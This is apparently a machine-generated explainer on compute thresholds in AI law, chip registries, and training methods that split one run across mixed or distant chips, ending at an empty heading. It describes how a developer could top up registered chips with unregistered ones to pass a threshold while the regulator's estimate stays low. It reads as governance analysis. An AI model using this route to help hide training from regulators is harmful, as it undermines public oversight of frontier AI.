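# Mixing registered and unregistered AI chips in one training run to cross a compute threshold

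## Compute thresholds, chip registries and the gap between them

Some AI laws and proposed treaties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Regulators could check whether a developer has crossed it by keeping a chip registry, an official record of who holds which AI chips and where, and estimating how much training those chips could have done. The check fails if some of the chips used in a run are unregistered. Rahman (2026) raises this problem in an appendix on chip tracking in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rahman warns that newer training methods, which can use several kinds of chip in one run, would allow evaders "to illicitly supplement new, tracked hardware with older, unregistered hardware" and so pass a threshold without the regulator noticing.

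The warning is a single sentence at the end of a passage that mostly favours registries. Rahman rates a registry combined with checks on chip location as highly effective against private actors and moderately effective against states, but does not estimate how much mixing hardware would reduce that effectiveness.

An unregistered chip here means any working AI chip that is not in the registry. It may predate the registry, fall outside its scope, or have been smuggled in, or its owner may never have declared it. A top-up is unregistered capacity that a developer adds to a training run on registered chips.

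Regulators use computation as a yardstick because they lack a better one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have preferred to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Computation can at least be measured, and it needs physical equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict who gets the chips, which they can hardly do with algorithms.

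### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the two are often confused because the names are so similar. A slow chip can perform as many FLOP as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the model. For a large language model of the dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

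training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is an approximation. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and about four in the backward pass, which is used to calculate how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

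The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually uses. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At the 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes, that is 370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. (The Commission prints 6.5.)

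Both formulas should give the same total for the same run, but they use different evidence. The first uses only the size of the model and the length of its training text. Someone who has only a list of chips has to use the second, and guess the utilisation and the time.

Mixing hardware does not change the count under the guidelines. Where a run uses chips of different speeds, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to take the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. For 1,000 H100s and 500 older A100s, which peak at 312 trillion FLOP per second each, the weighted average is about 763 trillion. Multiplying that average by 1,500 gives the same total as adding up the chips one by one. If chips join or leave partway through, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. A developer who makes a model by merging or averaging the weights of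 several others must also count the computation that trained those weights. This rule matters here because some methods for training on different types of chips merge copies of a model.

Besides the main training run, the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. A record of chips does not show which compute went to which use, so even a perfect record would give the regulator only an upper limit on the counted total.

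The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. It allows this margin mainly because developers often have to estimate before a run is complete. A good-faith report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore compatible with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold.

### The thresholds and their legal status

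There are two kinds of compute threshold. A model threshold is based on the number of operations that went into one model. A cluster threshold is based on the size of a group of connected chips, whatever they are used for, and crossing it triggers a duty to report or register the group. The table compares four sets of rules, and its third column assumes 1,000 H100s at the peak speed and utilisation used above.

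| Rule | Model threshold | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it | Cluster threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | about 8 months | none | in force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | over 6 years | none | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | over 6 years | 10^20 operations per second | revoked in January 2025 |
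| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | about 23 days | 16 H100-equivalents | proposal only |

Rahman lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from the same year. The research group Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Training any of the three would violate the proposed treaty. Llama and GPT-5 exceed the European threshold, but none of the three reaches the Californian one.

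Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives that number. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model that stays below the threshold, or appears to, can therefore still be designated. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

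A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It must also evaluate the model's safety, including through adversarial tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

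California followed when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must disclose a safety framework only if they also have gross annual revenues above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A small company could therefore cross the compute threshold, with or without unregistered chips, and not owe that disclosure. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that more legislation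 may then be necessary.

Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) lists SB 53 as current law in November 2026 and notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. Congress may still override SB 53. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

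Neither the EU nor California sets a cluster threshold, but the United States briefly had one. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered large clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum network speed. Ansari gives that minimum as 100 gigabits per second. Rahman, who cites both the order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule to implement it, gives 300. Neither figure has had legal force since the order was revoked in January 2025.

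The usual unit for comparing clusters built from different chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the speed of one H100. An A100 equals a little under a third of an H100-equivalent. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second was about 101,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues propose a threshold of 16, about 6,300 times lower.

Their proposed treaty is the strictest scheme in the literature. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Alongside its 16-chip limit, the treaty sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount attached to 16 H100s. They call these numbers best guesses, and nobody has adopted them.

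Other proposals differ widely from this one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight schemes for international verification, found that only four name any threshold. It puts their thresholds for an outright ban on training anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Two schemes besides Scher and colleagues' give a cluster size at which a licence or monitoring is required. The thresholds are 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

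### From a list of chips to a ceiling on training

A cluster threshold is meant to support a model threshold, and Scher and colleagues explain their choice of 16 H100s this way. At 50 percent utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. People could therefore do small, permitted training on undeclared chips, while a banned run would be too slow to be practical. This reasoning holds for a small cluster working alone, but it is weaker when registered chips have already done most of the training, because the small cluster then has to supply only the remaining compute.

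A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk proposed a registry that would record each advanced chip's owner and the unique number that manufacturers already put on the chip. The registry's keeper would update the entry at every sale and note which chips had broken or gone out of use. The essay considers this feasible mainly because fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can make such chips, so the record could begin at the factory. A government agency would be the most likely keeper, though an international body or an industry association could also do it. Owners of many chips would also have to register their large training runs beforehand, since a list of owners does not show what anyone is training.

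Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters instead of individual chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a list of every cluster above the limit, with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

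Smaller groups of chips could lawfully stay unregistered. The authors considered registering every sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once countries have catalogued the clusters. Their draft forbids owners to combine such chips into an undeclared cluster or use them for prohibited training, but it leaves them out of the count. Even the strictest proposal would therefore leave some chips unregistered by design.

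With such a list in hand, a regulator could apply the hardware formula in reverse. It would add up the peak speeds of all the chips that a developer owns or rents, then multiply by a plausible utilisation and by the time that has passed:

ceiling = total peak speed of registered chips × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer has 2,000 registered H100s. At 50 percent utilisation and 16-bit speed, the chips can perform about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the 90 days between two updates of the list. That is under the European threshold of 10^25, and the regulator might reasonably turn its attention elsewhere. But the same chips could have reached the threshold after 117 days, so the accuracy of this upper limit depends on how well the regulator knows when the run began.

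The ceiling also depends on assumptions that no list of chips can settle. If the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling doubles, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A regulator who wanted a figure that no developer could exceed would have to assume 8-bit arithmetic and 100 percent utilisation, which gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the same 90 days. That ceiling would be of little use, because it would cast suspicion on many firms that had done no training on that scale. A realistic ceiling is more informative, but a fairly small number of unregistered chips is enough to make it wrong.

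A high ceiling on the compute that registered chips could supply is weak evidence of a large training run. The owner of 50,000 chips may be using them for hundreds of small projects, or to serve finished models to customers. The registry is most useful when the ceiling is low, because a low ceiling seems to rule out a large run. That inference is unreliable if the owner may also have unregistered chips.

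No general registry of AI chips appears to exist in December 2026, and the literature treats one as something yet to be built. The Chip Security Act, an American measure about confirming where exported chips are, is narrower than a general registry. Ansari reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None had an independent technical means of checking whether the figures were right or whether developers had disclosed every run.

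### What a top-up changes

If the developer with 2,000 registered H100s adds enough unregistered chips to finish at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its legal position is the same as if every chip had been registered. Article 51 refers to the computation used for training, and neither it nor California's definition mentions the hardware that performed it. The developer must still notify the AI Office within two weeks and faces the same fines if it doesn't.

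The developer still benefits, because the regulator's total is still 7.7 × 10^24. Adding unregistered chips does not make the run lawful, but it removes the evidence that the run needed reporting.

This differs from the case that occupies most of Rahman's paper, in which a developer hides an entire run by splitting it among many small clusters. A registry works well in that case because training over slow connections wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips and must keep all of them unregistered. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden run would cost about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10^26. In those scenarios, mixing different chips has no advantage over using a single type. A top-up is easier for the evader because most of the hardware is legal and registered, and only the shortfall has to come from unregistered chips.

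However, a developer with thousands of registered chips is a known company. It has staff who could talk, and it probably has a product the Commission can test and records it can demand. If those records give the size of the model and the amount of training text, the first formula gives the true total compute, however many chips the registry missed. To hide that total, the developer would also have to falsify its records, which is more serious than leaving some old chips off a form.

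Today's regulators would lose no evidence to the weakness Rahman identified, because they have no registry. The weakness would begin to matter once a registry existed and officials treated a low ceiling as a reason to leave a developer alone. The number of missing chips would then depend a good deal on when the registry started. If it covered only new sales, every working AI chip sold before that date would start out unregistered.

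## Dividing one training run among unequal chips

A top-up is useful to a developer only if the added chips make the run faster. With ordinary training software, adding slower chips can slow the run down, because the faster chips have to wait for them. Over the past few years, researchers have built systems that divide one run unevenly among unequal chips. The best of these systems achieve most of the mixture's available speed, provided the chips have good connections.

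### The slowest chip sets the pace

The simplest way to spread a run over many chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the model. At each training step, the software divides a batch of text among the chips, and each chip calculates how the model should change to predict its own share better. The chips then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the average to every copy. No chip can start the next step until all have finished, because otherwise the copies would no longer match.

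Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Poplar*, a 2025 paper on a system of that name, express this as a formula. If chip number i needs time tᵢ for its share, the step lasts

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

and chip i stands idle for T − tᵢ. Engineers call a chip that holds up the others a straggler.

An H100 runs at 989 trillion FLOP per second and an A100 at 312 trillion. If each gets half the batch, the H100 finishes in less than a third of the time the A100 needs, then waits. The pair runs at 624 trillion FLOP per second, the speed of two A100s, which is slower than the H100 alone. If the H100 gets 76 percent of the batch and the A100 gets 24 percent, they finish together, and their combined speed is 1,301 trillion FLOP per second.

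The same thing happens in a large cluster. Suppose the developer with 2,000 registered H100s adds 1,000 A100s. With an equal split, all 3,000 chips work at the pace of an A100, so the cluster's peak speed falls by more than half. With a proportional split, it rises by up to 16 percent. But if coordinating the mixture wastes more than about 14 percent of the combined speed, the run is slower than it was on the H100s alone.

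### Dividing data, layers and parts of layers

The most direct remedy is to divide the data unevenly, as Poplar does. Before training starts, Poplar runs short timed trials on every chip, increasing the batch size until the memory is full. It then searches for the division of the data that leaves the least computing power idle. The trials are necessary because a chip's specifications are a poor guide to its working speed. For example, the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions of the A100 have the same peak speed, but Zhang and colleagues found that the 80-gigabyte version processed data faster because it could take bigger batches.

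A model too big for one chip needs a different method, called pipeline parallelism. A language model's layers process text one after another, so the software can divide them into consecutive stages and place each stage on its own chips. It feeds the batch through in small portions, called micro-batches, so that all the stages are busy at once, as on an assembly line. The slowest stage again sets the pace, so faster chips should get more layers.

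However, layers are a coarse unit. In *ETH*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model cut into eight stages of five layers, where moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20 percent. Data can be divided much more finely. The batches that trained DeepSeek-V3 contained at least 251 times as many pieces of text as the model has layers. Yu and colleagues' system therefore builds several complete pipelines out of different chips and gives the faster ones more data.

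In the third method, tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside each layer and exchange partial results after each layer, which requires a lot of communication. Guo, Daudjee and colleagues (2025), in *Zorse*, compared it with data parallelism on several types of rented server and found it competitive only where the links between chips were very fast. They concluded that it is unsuitable for mixed clusters.

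*HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) splits individual layers across chips, but only among identical chips inside one well-connected machine. Its worked example has eight chips of three types in three machines. Standard software, which has to divide the work symmetrically, would take an estimated 41.5 seconds per step. HexiScale cuts the estimate to 25.6 seconds by splitting individual layers on the fastest machine, giving the slower machines fewer layers, and sending different amounts of data down two pipelines.

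Most systems combine these methods, which creates too many possible divisions to try them all. *HetAuto* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 10^110 ways to divide an 80-layer model among 1,024 chips in three clusters. Each system therefore includes a planner, a program that searches for a good division. Much of the difference between the systems comes from how well their planners search.

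### Unequal memory

A chip that is three times as fast as another can do three times the work only if it has enough memory for that work. Speed and memory grew roughly in proportion across Nvidia's earlier generations, but the H100 is more than three times as fast as the 80-gigabyte A100 and, in its common version, has the same amount of memory.

In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) trained a 32-layer model on chips from two vendors, one of which had nearly twice the other's working speed but half its memory. Dividing the layers by speed gave the faster chip 21 layers and the slower one 11, which overfilled the faster chip's memory. Giving the faster chip 8 layers and the slower one 24 fit in memory, but the combination reached only 55 trillion FLOP per second, less than either make reached on its own (70 and 86 trillion).

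The imbalance between chips grows with the size of the model. On a cluster with two versions of a Huawei chip, Yu and colleagues tested two earlier planners that balance the work by moving layers. With a 350-million-parameter model, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest. With 175 billion parameters, it took up to 1.92 times as long, and up to 32 percent of the computing power was idle. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, dividing the data instead of moving layers kept the ratio between 1.09 and 1.17, even when the chips' memory was far from proportional to their speed.

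Two other remedies are common. A chip can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them, which takes time but saves memory. It can also move data it isn't using into the server's ordinary memory. The Zorse system does both.

### Slow links

Chips inside a good server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes per second. Links between servers are much slower, and links between clusters are slower still. Averaging gradients involves every chip that holds a copy of the model, so one slow link delays them all. A pipeline needs far less traffic because each stage passes its results only to its neighbours, so designers usually put the boundary between two stages where the connection is slow.

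Qi and colleagues trained across clusters connected at about 10 gigabits per second, a tenth of the speed inside each cluster. They reduced waiting by sending data while the chips were calculating. Without this overlap, training steps took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. Guo and colleagues' largest test cluster spanned two regions of Amazon's cloud, where Zorse used 15 to 39 percent of the chips' peak speed. It used 52 to 63 percent on a cluster of better chips in one region.

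Chips that stay in step must exchange data often, so a developer who trains this way has a strong reason to put the unregistered chips close to the registered ones. DiLoCo methods avoid much of this traffic by letting groups of chips work separately for long stretches.

### Number formats and vendors' software

Each recent generation of Nvidia chips has added more compact number formats, which are faster and take up less memory. The V100 lacks bfloat16, a 16-bit format now common in training, and the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. The simplest solution is to use a format that all the chips support, but the newer chips can then lose more speed than the older chips add. An H100 peaks at roughly 1,980 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If it had to use 16-bit arithmetic to work with an A100, the two chips together would peak at 1,301 trillion.

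Different chips could use different number formats in the same run. Qi and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work and assume that each vendor's software is accurate enough in the chosen format. Even in the same format, two makes of chip can give slightly different answers because they add numbers in a different order. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four makes with the A100 by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each. The loss, which measures prediction error, differed from the A100's by 0.4 to 1.2 percent on average, within their limit of 1.5 percent.

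A100s and H100s run the same Nvidia software, but chips from different vendors have separate programming tools and communication libraries. The standard workaround is to send all data through the servers' main processors, which is slow. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a direct route between eight Nvidia H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs. Training often froze during development, and making it stable took extensive debugging.

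The finished system reached 98.2 percent of the all-Nvidia speed on one model and 94.4 percent on another. These figures are apparently per chip, since the mixed system had sixteen chips and the Nvidia baseline had eight. The test shows that the two vendors' software can work together. But the AMD server alone reached about 97 and 92 percent of the same baseline, so the test provides little evidence about mixing chips of very different speeds.

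*HetCCL* (2026), a paper on another communication library, reports that an Nvidia server paired with one from another vendor took only 7.6 percent longer per step than two Nvidia servers. A mixed cluster of four servers had 56 percent more throughput than two Nvidia servers and 64 percent more than two from the other vendor. If the cluster had two servers of each make, its throughput was about 80 percent of the combined throughput of the two pairs running separately.

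### How much speed the mixture delivers

Another system, *TANGRAM* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), groups similar chips into "islands", plans each island with software designed for identical chips, and joins the islands into a pipeline. The table shows what each system's designers measured.

| System | Test hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplar, by Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 8 chips of two types | standard software and an earlier mixed-chip system | 1.02 to 3.92 times the throughput |
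| HexiScale, by Yan and colleagues | mixed clusters, models of 7 to 30 billion parameters | earlier mixed-chip systems | 1.5 to 2.4 times |
| Zorse, by Guo and colleagues | 20 to 128 chips | three other systems, including HexiScale | fastest in every test, at 15 to 63 percent of peak speed |
| H2, by Tang and colleagues | 768 and 1,024 chips of three and four makes | the same chips in separate clusters | 77 to 109 percent of the summed throughput |
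| HetAuto, by Qi and colleagues | up to 736 chips in four clusters | an even division | up to 1.57 times |
| Tangram, by Tao and colleagues | 16 to 32 chips | earlier mixed-chip planners | up to 2.3 times |
| ETH, by Yu and colleagues | clusters of various chips | earlier mixed-chip systems | up to 2 times |
| AMD and Nvidia, by Hu and colleagues | 16 chips | 8 Nvidia chips | 94 to 98 percent, apparently per chip |

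Most of these results compare one mixed-chip system with another, and some of the baselines are weak. Poplar's gain of 3.92 times is over DeepSpeed, standard software that does not adjust for differences between chips. Its largest reported gain over Whale, which does adjust for them, is 1.98 times. The models tested had at most about a billion parameters.

A planner designed for mixed chips can even do worse than one that assumes all the chips are identical. Tao and colleagues report that Metis, a mixed-chip planner from 2024, was up to two times slower than Aceso, a good conventional planner, on the same mixed hardware. Metis has so many placements to search through that it leaves out useful techniques, such as recalculating results to save memory. In Qi and colleagues' test with 736 chips, Metis did not finish its search in 12 hours, and the best plan it had found by then was 30 percent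 slower than an even division.

For a regulator, the more useful comparison is with the same chips working separately, because it shows how much a top-up could add. H2 comes closest to this comparison, and at the largest scale. Tang and colleagues trained a model of 100 billion parameters, first on separate clusters of 256 chips and then on the clusters combined. The combination reached 109 percent of the separate clusters' total throughput with three makes of chip, and 104 percent with four. It could exceed 100 percent because chips with plenty of memory took the stages that need it most, which let the others work faster.

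But these two results depend on batches three and four times as large as before. With the batch size unchanged, the figures were 90 and 77 percent. Developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because very large ones make training less effective.

Yan and colleagues also found that HexiScale trained about as fast as uniform clusters with the same total peak speed. Guo and colleagues got a much worse result on 4 H100s and 16 A100s, where HexiScale used only 25 to 39 percent of peak speed. The H100s did not have enough memory for their fair share of the layers. Designers usually tune their own system more carefully than a rival's, which may explain part of the gap, but mixed chips clearly don't always match the speed of uniform ones.

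Zorse's 52 to 63 percent on the same 20 chips is the most relevant result for topping up a run with A100s. If Guo and colleagues used the customary definition of their measure, these figures are a little high because they count recalculated results as work done. Without the repeated work, the best figure would be about 47 percent, close to the 50 percent the European Commission assumes for ordinary runs.

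Adding chips does not always speed up training. Tao and colleagues began with four A100s, which took 32 seconds per step. Adding eight V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each cut this to 20 seconds, about three-quarters of the gain expected from their peak speeds. Four more V100s, with 16 gigabytes each and slower connections, made no difference, and Tangram's best plan left them out. A developer's unregistered chips can therefore contribute less to such a run than would be expected from their number.

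The tests were also short. Zhang and colleagues timed 50 steps, Qi and colleagues 30, and Hu and colleagues 500, while Zhang and colleagues report that a full training run of one Llama 2 model took 500,000. The tests are good evidence of speed, but weaker evidence that a mixed cluster would run for months without trouble.

### Why firms mix chips anyway

These systems exist mainly because firms want to keep using chips they have already bought. Chip makers release a new generation about every two years, but a chip stays useful for much longer. Tao and colleagues observe that firms keep earlier generations to spread the purchase cost over more years. *HexiSeq* (2026), a paper on training with long texts, says that cloud providers, industrial laboratories and universities often run V100s and other older chips alongside new ones.

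Limited supply is another reason to mix chips. Qi and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company Meituan, say from experience that buying a large number of identical high-end chips at once is often infeasible. They add that mixing chips with different prices and speeds can lower the total cost. Guo and colleagues report that cloud customers often have difficulty reserving more than 32 chips of one type, even from earlier generations, but can get a larger cluster by combining types. Meng and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say geopolitical tensions have also made large uniform clusters harder to build.

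Mixed hardware is therefore not in itself a sign of evasion. Using A100s alongside H100s is a common and sensible way to run a data centre, but an inspector who finds both would still have to check whether the A100s were in the registry.

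## Training across separate sites that run at different speeds

DiLoCo, a family of training methods developed mainly at Google, needs far less communication than the systems that divide every training step among unequal chips. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model, and the learners merge their copies only occasionally. The learners can therefore be in different buildings or regions, and in the newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, they can also run at different speeds. In April 2026 Google published a test of Decoupled DiLoCo on two types of its own chips. The method worked, but the training run was tiny by regulatory standards.

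### From local SGD to DiLoCo

In local SGD, each worker trains alone for a while, and then the workers average their results. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in many small steps. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that on convex problems, a simple class with no misleading low points, local SGD converges at the same rate as averaging at every step. For a run of T steps, it can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, or up to 1,000 for a million steps. The proof does not cover language models, because training them is not a convex problem.

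Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that a version of the idea works for language models anyway. Each learner takes a large number of steps alone, using a common training method called AdamW. The system then compares every learner's copy with the shared model from which they all started. If θ stands for the parameters of the shared model, θₘ for those of learner m's copy, and M for the number of learners, the average change is

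Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The system uses Δ to update the shared model as if it were an ordinary gradient. It also applies momentum, so each update carries over part of the direction of earlier ones. With eight learners, DiLoCo did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. It could also use chips that became available partway through training.

Each exchange in DiLoCo still involved the whole model at once, so the links had to handle large bursts of data. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) split the model into fragments and exchanged them one at a time while the learners kept training. This is hard to get right. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) rebuilt only the overlap of communication with training, without the fragments, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps with one group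 of settings and 500 with another. The paper concluded that the fragments are crucial for stability. Google had not released its code, so the 2026 team had to ask the Streaming DiLoCo researchers about some details.

Both methods have a milder form of the straggler problem. The learners rarely exchange data, but at each exchange they all wait for the slowest.

### SWARM and the problem of stale updates

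*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) had already combined machines of very different speeds. It divided the model into pipeline stages, with several interchangeable machines at each stage, and sent more work to the faster machines. In the paper's tests, 400 T4s, a small and slow Nvidia chip, processed 17.6 training samples per second, and 56 A100s processed 16.9. Together, the two groups processed 27.3 per second, or 79 percent of the sum of their separate rates.

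Each A100 in this test did the work of about seven T4s, a much wider gap than in Google's later experiment. But the test measured only throughput, and the researchers did not train a model from start to finish on the mixture. SWARM also suits small chips better than DiLoCo does, because each machine holds only one stage of the model, while a DiLoCo learner needs room for all of it. *DiLoCo-SWARM* (Senghaas, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods and reduced SWARM's synchronisation by up to 50 times without harming the results.

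In DiLoCo itself, the obvious way to avoid waiting is to merge each learner's changes as soon as they arrive. But a slow learner's changes are then stale, because the others have updated the shared model since that learner started. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, tried this with four learners running at simulated speeds. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was 41.35 when the learners waited for one another and about 44.3 when they did not.

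The result was just as bad when all four learners ran at the same speed, so slow chips were not the only cause. Liu and colleagues found that applying the changes one after another interfered with the momentum. They fixed this by updating the momentum only once every several merges and by giving slower learners fewer steps, so that a learner at half speed took 25 steps while the fastest took 50. Perplexity then stayed between 41.1 and 41.3 at all four levels of speed difference they tried. Their largest model had only 150 million parameters.

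### How Decoupled DiLoCo merges fast and slow learners

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a training method designed mainly to keep a run going when chips fail. In very large clusters some chip is always failing, and in ordinary training one failure stops the whole run. With this method, no learner waits for any other, so slow chips don't hold up the rest either.

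Each learner trains on its own share of the data. For each fragment of the model, it counts the steps taken and tokens processed since it last received an update to that fragment. After every step, it sends these counts to a central merging program, which the team calls the syncer, and continues training. In the team's experiments, the model had 24 fragments, each due for merging every 24 steps, so one fragment was merged at every step.

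When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, to report. The team usually set the quorum at one. With so low a quorum, the syncer would often merge the work of a single learner, so it stays open a little longer for others. The length of this waiting window (the team calls it a grace window) depends on how much time is to spare:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronise)

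The 2 is there because the team allowed two training steps for each exchange. The window can be set to any fraction of the spare time less than one. If a step takes 1 second, two steps take 2 seconds. If reaching the quorum and synchronising take 1.2 seconds in total, that leaves 0.8 seconds to spare, and a window of three-quarters of that lasts 0.6 seconds. A learner that finishes 0.2 seconds after the first is then included in the merge, but one that finishes 1 second after the first is not.

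A learner that misses the merge keeps training. Under the published algorithm, it replaces its own version of the fragment with the new shared one when that arrives. This discards the work it has done on that fragment since the previous exchange, even though its chips were busy the whole time.

The syncer next decides how much each learner's changes should count:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

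The team describes the first factor as the quantity of a learner's work and the second as its quality, since the same number of tokens is worth more in fewer, larger steps. Suppose two learners each process 1 million tokens per step, but one runs at half the speed. When a fragment is due, the fast learner has taken 24 steps and the slow one 12. Counting tokens in millions, their weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 1 = 12. The slow learner therefore gets a third of the total weight, which is also its share of the tokens.

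If the developer instead halves the slow learner's batch size so that it can keep up, the learner takes 24 steps and still processes 12 million tokens. Its weight is now 12 × 0.5 = 6, a fifth of the total. Smaller batches help older chips keep pace but reduce the weight given to their work.

The simplest way to merge the changes is a weighted average, in which wₘ is learner m's weight:

Δ = Σ wₘ(θ − θₘ) ÷ Σ wₘ

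The team uses this only for the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. Elsewhere it found that different learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so that they partly average away. With M learners, the average is only about 1/√M as long as each learner's own change, and the developer has to retune the run whenever M changes. The team's alternative, radial-directional averaging, averages the lengths and the directions separately. If vₘ = θ − θₘ and ‖vₘ‖ is its length, then

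Δ = (Σ wₘ‖vₘ‖ ÷ Σ wₘ) × the unit vector in the direction of Σ wₘ(vₘ ÷ ‖vₘ‖)

Suppose the two learners, with weights of 24 and 12, train a fragment with two parameters. The fast learner has changed the first parameter by 3 units, and the slow learner has changed the second by 1.5. A plain weighted average changes them by 2 and 0.5. Radial-directional averaging changes them by 2.24 and 1.12, which keeps the overall length of the change at 2.5, the weighted average of 3 and 1.5. The difference between the methods grows with the number of learners. With 16 learners, radial-directional averaging raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

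Finally, the syncer applies Δ with momentum, as in the original DiLoCo, and sends the new fragment to all the learners. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an operation on a slow learner adds as much to the legal count as one on a fast learner, however little weight the syncer gave it.

### The test on two types of chip

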